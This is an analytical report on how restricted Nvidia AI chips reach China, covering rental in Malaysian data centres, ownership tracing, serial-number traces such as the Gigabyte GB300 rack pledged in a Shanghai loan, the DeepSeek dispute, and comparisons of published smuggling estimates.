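Normally, only the cloud operator can connect a particular customer to particular chips. Its bills give the number of chips and the hours. Even without those details, a payment can be used to estimate the number of chips. Reuters found monthly agreements with Alibaba's unit worth about $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024. If an H100 cost $2 to $3 an hour to rent, that would pay for roughly 6,500 to 11,000 running around the clock.

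The operator knows much less about what a customer does with the chips. A customer who rents whole servers usually installs its own software, and an operator that looked through its customers' files would soon lose their business. The operator also earns money from the customer. In the hard-drive case, the data centre knew who its customer was and allegedly suggested using the Malaysian company that made the customer's identity harder for others to discover.

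BIS has nevertheless begun to rely on operators. Its January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. How well this works depends on the operator's willingness to turn business away.

Researchers can learn more from satellite images about a data centre than about who uses its chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that a data centre in northern China has 169 megawatts of power for its computers, based on images of the site and a model of its cooling equipment. It lists Alibaba as the chips' owner but only as their "likely" user. An outsider would have even less evidence of who uses the chips in a Malaysian building with several tenants.

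### Why the ultimate parent is hard to establish

To apply the November rule, someone has to trace a customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. Apex should be an easy case because Alibaba openly acknowledges owning it, but its immediate holding company and its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A clerk who recorded only the places of incorporation would miss that Alibaba runs its business from Hangzhou.

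The Kuala Lumpur company in the hard-drive case would take more work to trace. A register search turns up three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Some offshore registers don't publish shareholders' names, and a director may be a nominee, holding the post on someone else's behalf. Finding the Chinese company behind it would probably require bank records, the offshore company's own files or an employee willing to talk.

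An outsider can control a company without owning its shares. Liang notes that Alibaba Group Holding has contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's business in China. A large loan or a long supply contract can also give an outsider influence. If Megaspeed had ties like these, Nvidia's finding that it had no Chinese shareholders could be consistent with C4ADS's suspicions about its owners.

Even a complete ownership chart covers only the company that signed the contract. A Singaporean reseller, for example, could rent a thousand chips and pass the computing time on to a developer in Beijing. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese companies, but the operator may have no record of that developer.

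### Should Chinese companies be able to rent?

Supporters of lawful rental argue that it keeps chips where someone can inspect them. If the US government objects to a customer using a server in Johor, the landlord or the operator can cut that customer off, whereas nobody outside China can do this for a server in Shenzhen. Nvidia also sees rental as a way to maintain American leadership in AI, according to Thairath Online, and an Nvidia representative told Huang and Lin that the world's cloud services should run on American equipment rather than foreign competitors' equipment.

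Renting chips abroad may also reduce smuggling. People in the industry told Huang and Lin that developers were taking their data abroad because smuggling hardware into China had become harder. If that is right, a strict ban on renting would send some developers back to smugglers, although a smuggler would struggle to supply as many chips as Alibaba reserved at Megaspeed.

Critics reply that the controls are supposed to limit how much advanced computing Chinese companies can use, wherever the chips are, and that a model trained in Malaysia is just as useful as one trained in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason for its November rule, saying that companies shouldn't be able to get around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that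 remote access had been a consistent concern.

Some critics also worry that the Chinese military might use the chips. *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation into Alibaba's part in founding a laboratory with military ties. Alibaba called the investigation "groundless". Alibaba's part in founding the laboratory wouldn't establish that the laboratory's researchers used Megaspeed's chips. Inspecting the chips wouldn't settle that question, though the cloud operator's account records might help.

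The critics are right that rental gives away most of what the controls are meant to withhold. Renting is less convenient than owning chips at home, as the engineers' eight weeks of preparation suggest, but they still returned with a model. The inspection argument supports licensing rentals more than leaving them unregulated, because a licence could require operators to identify their customers and record chip hours. The argument also depends on choosing operators that let inspectors in. Megaspeed apparently didn't want Nvidia's staff to look in some of its boxes, so renting from it did little to keep those chips open to inspection.

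## Tracing machines found in China back to their buyers

Once a server is in Shanghai, nobody outside China can inspect it or cut off its user. But it usually still has its serial number, and if that number becomes public, outsiders can start tracing the server back to its buyer.

### From a serial number to the first buyer

A server's serial number can come from a label, a photograph, a document or the server's own management software. Several server makers have a warranty page where anyone can enter a serial number and get the model, and often the date the warranty began. The page doesn't name the buyer, but the server maker can find the name in its sales records. The first buyer and each later owner then have to explain what they did with the machine.

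A journalist can look up the warranty without anyone's help, but the server maker may refuse to name the first buyer. That buyer could be a smuggler or an honest company that sold the server on, and usually only an investigator can force it to hand over resale records. A label can also be false, as in the alleged relabelling for the Super Micro inspection, and a technician may have moved a board of chips into a different server.

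Most public evidence of restricted chips in China has no serial number, so it is useful for other things.

| Trace | Presence in China | Number of chips | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market stall or online advert | Weak unless someone sees and tests the chip | The seller's claim about stock | Rarely anything |
| Tender | Good for a completed purchase, poor for an invitation to bid | Exact, but usually small | The last seller |
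| Research paper | Fair, since the authors may have rented chips abroad | Sometimes, for one experiment | Nothing |
| Repair shop | Very good | Repairs per month, not chips in the country | Nothing, unless the shop shares serial numbers |
| Loan filing | Good if the lender checked the machines | Exact for the pledged machines | The first buyer, if the filing has a serial number and the maker cooperates |

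### Markets, tenders and repair shops

In June 2023, eight months after the first US controls, Reuters reporters asked for A100s in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district. Two vendors there offered small numbers at about $20,000 each, roughly twice the usual price. In all, Reuters spoke to ten vendors in mainland China and Hong Kong, who said small numbers were easy to get. Vendors have an incentive to exaggerate, and several may have relied on the same supplier, so adding up their offers could count some chips more than once. The price is more informative, and suggests that the controls had made A100s scarce but that a determined buyer could still find a few.

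The Wall Street Journal searched online a year later and by July 2024 had found more than 70 sellers advertising what they claimed were restricted Nvidia chips. It contacted 25 of them. In August The New York Times reported that representatives of 11 companies in the Shenzhen market had told its reporters they sold or transported banned chips. One vendor showed the reporters messages about delivering servers with more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong for $103 million. That comes to about $50,000 a chip, compared with about $35,000 in the Earthmade case, a believable markup for smuggled goods. The messages are better evidence than an advert because they describe a particular deal, but they don't identify the machines.

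Tenders are more reliable because Chinese universities and government bodies have to publish many of their purchases. In January 2024 Reuters reported finding more than 100 tenders in which state bodies bought A100s after the 2022 controls. Most purchases were small. For example, Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, bought six chips in May 2023 to train a model.

That April, Reuters published the results of a second search, of hundreds of tenders, for chips the United States had restricted more recently. It found ten Chinese buyers that had obtained them in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte, through little-known local resellers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the resellers had acquired the equipment before the rules tightened in November 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*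 (2026). A reseller that already had a server in a Chinese warehouse in October 2023 could lawfully have sold it to a university the following January. Serial numbers would have settled this, because the server makers know when each machine left the factory.

The notice of a completed purchase normally names the seller, which is the last company in the chain, and a serial number leads to the first company. A reporter with both would only have to identify the companies in between.

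Documents about planned purchases are much weaker evidence, because developers may never manage to buy the chips they plan for. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for about 115,000 Nvidia chips at some three dozen data centres in western China.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that Chinese distributors were selling Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that was illegal to send to China without a licence. The report drew on sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people involved in the deals. A contract is more useful than a vendor's offer because it records the model, quantity and price that two parties agreed on, but it doesn't prove delivery.

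Reuters found even better evidence in repair shops that restricted chips were in China. In July 2025 it reported that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's restricted AI chips, mostly H100s and A100s. One handled up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another said it handled up to 200. The repairs are also evidence that the chips were being used, since some had been running around the clock for years. Their owners couldn't easily go to Nvidia, which doesn't service restricted products in China.

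It is hard to estimate the number of chips from the number of repairs, partly because the same chip can break twice. Even without repeats, 500 repairs a month could come from 20,000 chips if 30% break each year, or from 200,000 if 3% do. The shops probably had the serial numbers of everything they repaired, but they had no reason to give customers' details to a reporter.

In September 2026, *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network* (Connor, 2026) described a report on restricted chips reaching China through universities, Southeast Asian trade routes and opaque corporate networks. That report is probably the C4ADS study of shipments to Hong Kong and China, which also examined Megaspeed, the importer in the headline. Like C4ADS's count of shipments, a search of university tenders misses purchases whose papers don't name a chip, such as a tender for a "high-performance server".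 Universities are also easier to find than private companies, which don't have to publish their orders, so universities' share of the known purchases may be much larger than their share of the chips.

### Servers as collateral

Loan filings cover some of those private companies. A lender that accepts servers as collateral has a good reason to record the model, the quantity and sometimes the serial number, because otherwise the borrower could pledge the same machines to two banks.

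The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), a Reuters investigation published on 25 November, used dozens of filings in a credit registry run by China's central bank. The filings come from financing deals by companies linked to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed. They list up to 764 AI servers and computing modules valued at $270 million, and $31 million of networking equipment. Much of the equipment was at the Yangtze River Delta supercomputing centre in Shanghai.

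Up to 512 of the servers come from five leases that the cloud company Century Litong arranged between May and December 2024. The other 252 items are modules that another company, Wuhu Century Longteng, pledged as collateral for a $70 million loan in April 2026. The documents don't include the modules' location, so it would be wrong to count all 764 items as being in Shanghai.

Reuters cautioned that the records don't establish whether the servers contained banned chips, or when and how they entered China. One entry nearly identifies the chips. It describes 128 servers, worth up to $450,000 each, with eight graphics processors per server, and gives their computing power as "989 PFLOPs". An H100 runs at 989 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, so 1,024 of them would reach about 1,013 petaflops. Whoever filled in the form probably took 989 from Nvidia's specifications and either rounded the number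 of chips to 1,000 or confused the units.

But the H800, which Nvidia sold to China lawfully until the autumn of 2023, has the same 16-bit speed, and so does the H200. The price is high for a server with chips of that generation, which could mean that the buyer paid a smuggler's markup or that H800s had become scarce. A serial number would have been far more useful than the speed.

### The Gigabyte rack

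Two days after the Reuters report, Bloomberg published a serial number trace from the same data centre. Its reporters Andy Lin, Mackenzie Hawkins and Kari Soo Lindberg had found loan documents in which Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The lender, Shanghai Innovation Bank, had agreed to lend 96 million yuan, or about $14 million. The documents specified the rack's serial number and went to Chinese regulators that November, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), the Bloomberg report as carried by The Business Times.

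Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Taiwan's Gigabyte had built the rack. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Gigabyte then refused to name the first buyer, citing company policy.

Gigabyte said more after the article appeared. On 29 November it told investors that the number belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. At a press conference the next day, its spokesperson Vincent Liu said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that the company didn't know how it got there. The press had located the rack using a Chinese loan document and a warranty page, apparently before Gigabyte knew it was missing.

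A single rack of the kind shipped as a "sample" has as many chips as nine ordinary AI servers, is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle.

The loan is a bad measure of how much hardware was involved. At the price in Megaspeed's 2025 order, a GB300 rack costs about $3.2 million, so $14 million would buy more than four. Someone who knew only the size of the loan could easily have guessed 300 chips instead of 72. Shuoyao may have pledged other assets too, or the bank may have based the loan partly on the company's income.

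When a second company, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, it described a server with GB200 chips at the same site and also listed 32 servers with H200s. BIS had not yet begun considering licences for H200 sales to China case by case, so a lawful import is hard to imagine. But the serial number trace Bloomberg described was for Shuoyao's rack, and the route of Kezhan's machines is even less clear.

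### What is missing between Malaysia and Shanghai

Gigabyte hasn't named its Malaysian customer. According to AsiaOne, Gigabyte also declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, although Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to Stan. The rack may have passed through Megaspeed, but its presence in a building with links to Alice Huang doesn't prove that it did.

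The rack may also not be in Shanghai, though that is unlikely. Newtalk reports that on 30 November Gigabyte still couldn't confirm where the rack was, and was comparing its records with customs papers and asking the customer for proof. A borrower could copy the serial number of a machine it doesn't have and use it to defraud a bank. Banks usually check collateral worth millions, but nobody has published a photograph or an inspection report from the site. The match between the filing and Gigabyte's shipment is therefore stronger evidence of where the rack started than of where it is now.

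Gigabyte's statements about its export licence could lead investigators to the customer. DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) describes the licence as American. At the time, a sale to Malaysia normally needed a US licence only if the buyer belonged to a Chinese group. If BIS issued the licence, it should already have the customer's name and declared end use on file. Newtalk mentions an export licence but not which government issued it, so it may have been Taiwan's permit for strategic goods.

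Malaysia could also check whether its trade ministry has a permit for this rack, because the rack arrived after the country's permit rule took effect. If there is no permit and the rack is in China, whoever sent it there probably broke Malaysian law as well. This shipment also has a serial number, a rough date and a first buyer whose name Gigabyte knows.

Nobody had announced charges over the rack by 30 November, and Gigabyte said neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. Gigabyte called itself a victim and said it would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of contract. The company had required written assurances against diversion and told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It believed it had sent the same customer further small shipments after the rack. Those machines should be the next to look for, and Gigabyte already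 has their serial numbers.

### Why a few good traces don't give a total

A machine listed in a loan filing or seen in a repair shop is strong evidence that at least one restricted chip reached China. It doesn't help much in estimating how many others did, because most owners never pledge their servers as collateral, publish a tender or take a chip to a shop that talks to reporters. The machines that do come to light also aren't a random sample, because companies short of cash are more likely to borrow against their servers and heavily used chips are more likely to break.

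With enough serial numbers, researchers could estimate the total number of chips from the overlap between two lists. Suppose repair shops provided 500 serial numbers, loan filings provided 400, and 10 appeared on both lists. If the lists were independent samples, the total would be about 500 × 400 ÷ 10, or 20,000 chips. But the lists would not be independent, and nobody has published close to that many serial numbers, so estimates of the total rely on other evidence, including market reporting.

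These traces also come late. An advert can appear within days of a delivery, but it is the weakest evidence in the table. The Gigabyte rack left for Malaysia about a year before the filing that exposed it, and a chip may run for several years before it needs a repair. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) also points out that serial numbers often help only after the fact. By then the Chinese user has had most of the chips' benefit. Tracing can still help a server maker stop supplying a customer, or help prosecutors find the people who arranged the shipment.

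The method may become harder to use now that borrowers know reporters read their filings, which gives them a reason to leave out serial numbers. Their lenders may still insist on including them.

### DeepSeek's chips: a dispute without serial numbers

The long argument over how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek got its chips shows how hard such claims are to test without a serial number. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for about 2.79 million chip-hours. These figures are consistent, since that many chips would finish the work in about 57 days. But they cover only one model, and DeepSeek could have owned many more chips than it used to train V3.

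In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon published the same number, but for all chips of the H100's generation, including models that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. It estimated that only about 10,000 were H100s. Its estimate therefore did not confirm Wang's claim, which implied five times as many of the banned H100s.

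A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia responded that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official may have had intelligence that the government couldn't publish. Nvidia has good records of its own sales, but it can't easily rule out that DeepSeek got chips from someone else.

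That September DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s and had used them in early work on another model, R1. This wasn't an admission of smuggling, because the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought thousands of A100s before the 2022 controls. An identical chip bought two years later would probably have been contraband, and an investigator could tell the two apart only by their histories.

The dispute then moved to Blackwell chips, which had never been sold lawfully to China. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using Blackwells from servers that had passed inspection in data centres abroad before smugglers took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such smuggling "farfetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it. Two months later a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably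 at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The Gigabyte rack makes that accusation more believable because it suggests that someone can get even a very large Blackwell system from Southeast Asia to China. It isn't evidence about DeepSeek, though. An official or a journalist would need a serial number from a machine DeepSeek uses to provide that evidence, and none of these public claims included one.

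## Estimates of how many chips were diverted

Researchers have too few serial numbers to count smuggled machines, so they estimate the total from court cases, news reports, sellers' adverts and trade statistics. Their middle estimates for 2024 and 2025 together come to roughly 400,000 chips or a little more. The ranges are very wide, and in one estimate the top is about 45 times the bottom.

### Published estimates since 2023

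In 2023, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent". It estimated how many chips Chinese buyers could smuggle if they set up large schemes, rather than how many had already been smuggled.

Two years later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were actually smuggled. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers simulated two smuggling routes, drawing a new random value for each unknown on every run. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers abroad and send them on. In the second, a real cloud company buys large lots from server makers and sends part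 of them to China.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is close to the simulation's median, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. Smugglers brought $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over the next three months, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The figure is based on black-market prices, which can be one and a half to two times what the server maker charged, so it isn't directly comparable with the values in US indictments.

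Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the largest estimate of the total, 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Researchers calculate H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power, by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). In Epoch's case list, an A100 counts as about 0.3 and a B200 as about 2.5, so the 660,000 equivalents represent about 466,000 physical chips. The 660,000 figure and CNAS's 140,000 use different units and cover different periods.

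ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives the figures as Epoch restated them:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | 90% interval | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 | 312,000 |
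| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 | 480,000 |
| Financial Times | April–July 2025 | 24,000 | none | 44,000 |

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's ranges for the number and size of Chinese dealers. If CNAS misjudged the dealers, the later estimates probably share some of the error. ChinaTalk's interval is also surprisingly narrow, given how uncertain its starting figure was.

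### Epoch's estimate, from inputs to interval

Epoch estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways and combined the results. One estimate starts with chips leaving the lawful supply chain, and the other starts with chips on sale in China.

The first estimate, from Epoch, starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of those equivalents, Megaspeed for 111,000, and all the other cases for 30,000. For the two largest cases, Epoch uses ranges instead of the alleged totals. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers, and between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, went to China.

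A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of both ranges:

106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch then allows for false or exaggerated allegations by assuming that about 80% of what remains is accurate. That leaves 153,000. Finally, it assumes that journalists and investigators have discovered about 24.5% of all diversion:

153,000 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 620,000

The full model draws random values for every input and repeats the calculation many times. Its median for this side is about 530,000, somewhat below the hand calculation, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mostly because the detection rate is uncertain. With the other inputs fixed, the estimate would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 255,000 at 60%.

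Nobody has measured the detection rate, so Epoch based its estimate partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The main text gives the upper end of the range as 80%, but a note gives 60%. The model probably used 60%, because the median of 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%, as it would be in the skewed distributions Epoch uses elsewhere.

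For the second estimate, Epoch assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers were selling restricted chips in China in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 a year. Typical values from those ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give a total of 120,000. Because some buyers smuggle chips without a dealer, Epoch assumed that 82% of the chips pass through dealers, which raises the total to about 146,000. The simulation also allows for a few very large dealers, which raise its results. The Financial Times reported that one large dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in three months of 2025.

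Over both years, the dealer-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averaged random draws from this estimate and the case-based one, giving more weight to the case-based one. High draws lie much further from the median than low ones, so averaging raised the combined median to 660,000. It also narrowed the interval, because extreme draws from the two estimates rarely coincided. This narrowing is only justified to the extent that their errors are independent. Several cases appear on both lists, and many of the dealer figures come from the same few newspapers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

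The estimate also depends heavily on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Epoch multiplies by 0.8 and divides by 0.245, so each H100-equivalent on the case list adds about 3.3 to the first estimate. By the rough calculation above, that estimate would be about 440,000 if none of the missing chips went to China and 810,000 if they all did.

### Why trade figures mislead

Sales figures by country can mislead as a guide to diversion, because they may record where customers are billed rather than where chips are shipped. Singapore is the best-known example of a country that buys far more chips on paper than it seems to use. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia listed $23.7 billion of sales under Singapore, 18% of its revenue, but reported that goods shipped there made up less than 2%. The sales were sorted by billing address, and many companies are billed through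 a Singapore office.

The difference does not measure smuggling, because it would be just as large if every customer were honest. Counting all of it as smuggled chips would imply at least $21 billion worth. At about $34,000 a chip, the average for Megaspeed's imports, that is about 620,000 chips in one year, well above Epoch's median estimate for two years.

The figures for Malaysia are at least for goods that were shipped. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems there in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Its article *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives a figure of $2.74 billion for April. The article calls the goods GPUs, but this figure also comes from Taiwan's trade office and probably covers computers in general, as the March figure does.

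Such a surge has good lawful explanations. Developers were filling new data centres, and buyers were rushing to beat the AI Diffusion Rule's May deadline. Malaysia also builds servers. TrendForce (2025) reported that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn assembles racks and motherboards there. Parts for these plants count as imports, and the finished machines can go to customers anywhere. On the other hand, Taiwan's figures leave out shipments from other countries, such as the servers that Megaspeed's supplier flew from Los Angeles.

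Comparing two countries' records of the same trade works better. Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch's April estimate, did this for Malaysia and China in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The direction of the gap fits smuggling, because selling these chips is legal inside China. The importer therefore has little reason to lie to Chinese customs, while the exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to hide the destination.

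An eight-chip server cost $281,000 in the Earthmade case. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 85,000 chips, or 18% of Epoch's median estimate for the two years. This figure covers only one route, so it is compatible with Epoch's larger estimate. It is also a useful check because it doesn't depend on indictments or dealers' stories.

Part of the gap could still come from legal trade. Customs services generally record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by their destination. If a Malaysian plant sold an ordinary server to a company in Hong Kong, which resold it in Shenzhen, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong. An investigator could distinguish these sales from smuggling by checking individual declarations, but not from the published totals.

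### Comparing the estimates with the cases

Of the server counts from the Keelung, Aperia and Super Micro cases, only Keelung's gives a reasonably firm count of AI chips. At eight chips each, its 130 servers would hold 1,040, of which 448 never left Taiwan. The same conversion gives 7,336 chips for the 917 servers in the Aperia case and 16,856 for the 2,107 units in the Super Micro audit, but the Aperia servers may not all have held AI chips, and many of the Super Micro units were allegedly dummies.

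The official US total is also of little help. The Departments of Commerce and Justice said that six investigations with 17 defendants involved "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, but gave no number of chips. The total value of the five US cases described earlier depends mostly on how the Super Micro case is counted. The total is about $3 billion if everything Super Micro's customer bought is included, but only about $1 billion if that case is counted as the $510 million that prosecutors specifically say went to China.

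The same choice affects the number of chips. The table compares the entries on Epoch's list with the number of chips that went to China according to prosecutors or a guilty plea. Where a case has only a dollar value, the middle column converts it to chips using the Earthmade price.

| Case | Chips said to have gone to China | On Epoch's list |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 14,500 | 80,000 |
| Earthmade | 8,500 | Charged later |
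| Houston | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX | Up to 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Keelung | 592 | Charged later |
| Tampa | 400 | 400 |
| Megaspeed | None | 50,000 |
| Aperia and Li Ming | None | 15,600 |
| Dealers and others in news reports | None | 9,300 |
| Total | About 27,000 | About 157,000 |

Some of Epoch's entries are themselves estimates. The two Singapore entries total $390 million, the sum prosecutors mentioned in March 2025, and Epoch assumes all of it paid for H100s at $25,000 each. Epoch lists 1,600 chips for ALX, eight times the "more than 200" in press accounts, so it apparently counted each item as a server with eight chips.

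Dividing these totals by Epoch's median of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 gives very different results:

27,000 ÷ 466,000 ≈ 6%

157,000 ÷ 466,000 ≈ 34%

Across Epoch's interval, the first share ranges from 2% to 13% and the second from 14% to 74%. The periods don't match exactly, since some Earthmade purchases date from 2023 and some of the Keelung exports may have happened in 2026. More importantly, Epoch assumed a detection rate of about a quarter to get its total, so the 34%, which comes from dividing its cases by that total, largely reproduces the assumption and isn't an independent measure of how much smuggling is detected.

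The 6% is a fairer measure of what governments have publicly alleged in enough detail to count the chips. Public records alone show far fewer chips. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases between July 2025 and January 2026, plus the $13.4 million in shipments described earlier. At ordinary server prices, those shipments would hold about 400 chips, so C4ADS documented roughly 450 in all, or about 0.1% of Epoch's median estimate.

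### Counting smuggling networks from two lists

Biologists count animals with the overlap calculation suggested earlier for serial numbers, and call it capture-recapture. Applied to two lists of smuggling networks, one from prosecutors, say, and one from journalists, it could estimate how many networks exist without a guessed detection rate. If the journalists' list is a random sample, the share of it that prosecutors also found should be about the same as the share of all networks that prosecutors found:

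m ÷ n2 = n1 ÷ N, so N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of networks on both, and N is the total number of networks. If prosecutors know of 12 networks, journalists know of 15, and three are on both lists, the estimate is 12 × 15 ÷ 3, or 60 networks.

Now suppose journalists read the indictments and write about six more of the prosecutors' cases. Their list grows to 21 and the overlap to nine, so the estimate falls to 12 × 21 ÷ 9, or 28. The number of smugglers hasn't changed, but the estimate has fallen by more than half because the journalists found those six cases through the prosecutors.

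Reporters often learn about companies suspected of smuggling AI chips from officials and court papers, and officials often open inquiries after reading the news. The Malaysian police investigation began after US allegations, and much of the reporting on Megaspeed drew on people familiar with US inspections. Large, careless networks are also more likely than small, careful ones to appear on both the press and official lists of cases. Both effects make an estimate based on the overlap between the lists too low.

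Anonymous names raise the estimate instead. Epoch's list includes brokers known only as "William" and "Mike", and US prosecutors call Super Micro's customer "Company-1". If a newspaper and an indictment describe the same network under different names, a researcher will miss the match. In the first example, missing one of the three shared networks would raise the estimate from 60 to 90.

A researcher could reduce the feedback by counting only networks that each side found before the other made them public. With so few cases, the overlap might then be one or two networks, or zero, in which case the formula gives no answer. Even a good count of networks would not give the number of chips, since Super Micro's alleged scheme moved thousands and a college student on Epoch's list moved six.

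### Nvidia's objections and the estimators' reply

Nvidia's position has changed. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. By October 2026, the company was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and a non-factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

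Huang still maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. He placed the smuggling among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop it alone. His concession establishes that chips are smuggled, but not how many.

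Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3% of global AI computing power, which could reasonably be called a "drop in the bucket." But they would be roughly a third of what China has, because Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the world's total since 2022 at only about 10%. CNAS's estimate for 2024 was lower, with smuggled chips making up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year and a median of 10%. For a policy meant to limit China's computing power, the share of China's total is what matters, and even 10% would be hard to call negligible.

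Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, answered Nvidia's earlier denials in November 2026. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government began allowing their sale there in December 2025. Epoch's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 alone is seven times as high, though many of those chips would be other models.

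Grunewald also cites the servers' power needs. Super Micro's customer was reportedly a Bangkok company called OBON, and its $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts. Thailand's total data-centre capacity is only a few hundred megawatts, so one little-known company would have had difficulty running all those servers there. This supports the higher count for the Super Micro case, but it doesn't show how many of the servers went to China.

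Huang's account of distant customers fits cases such as the property company in Tampa better than it fits Megaspeed and Aperia, which were official Nvidia partners. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty. Nvidia's serial-number records could improve the estimates of what these partners bought.

The detection rate remains the weakest part of the case for a high total. Dividing by a quarter means assuming that undiscovered smugglers moved three times as many chips as the discovered ones. If large schemes are much easier to notice, the undiscovered ones may be mostly small, and the true total could be near the bottom of Epoch's range. But the largest alleged scheme apparently operated for about two years before the public heard of it, so it is hard to rule out others of that size.

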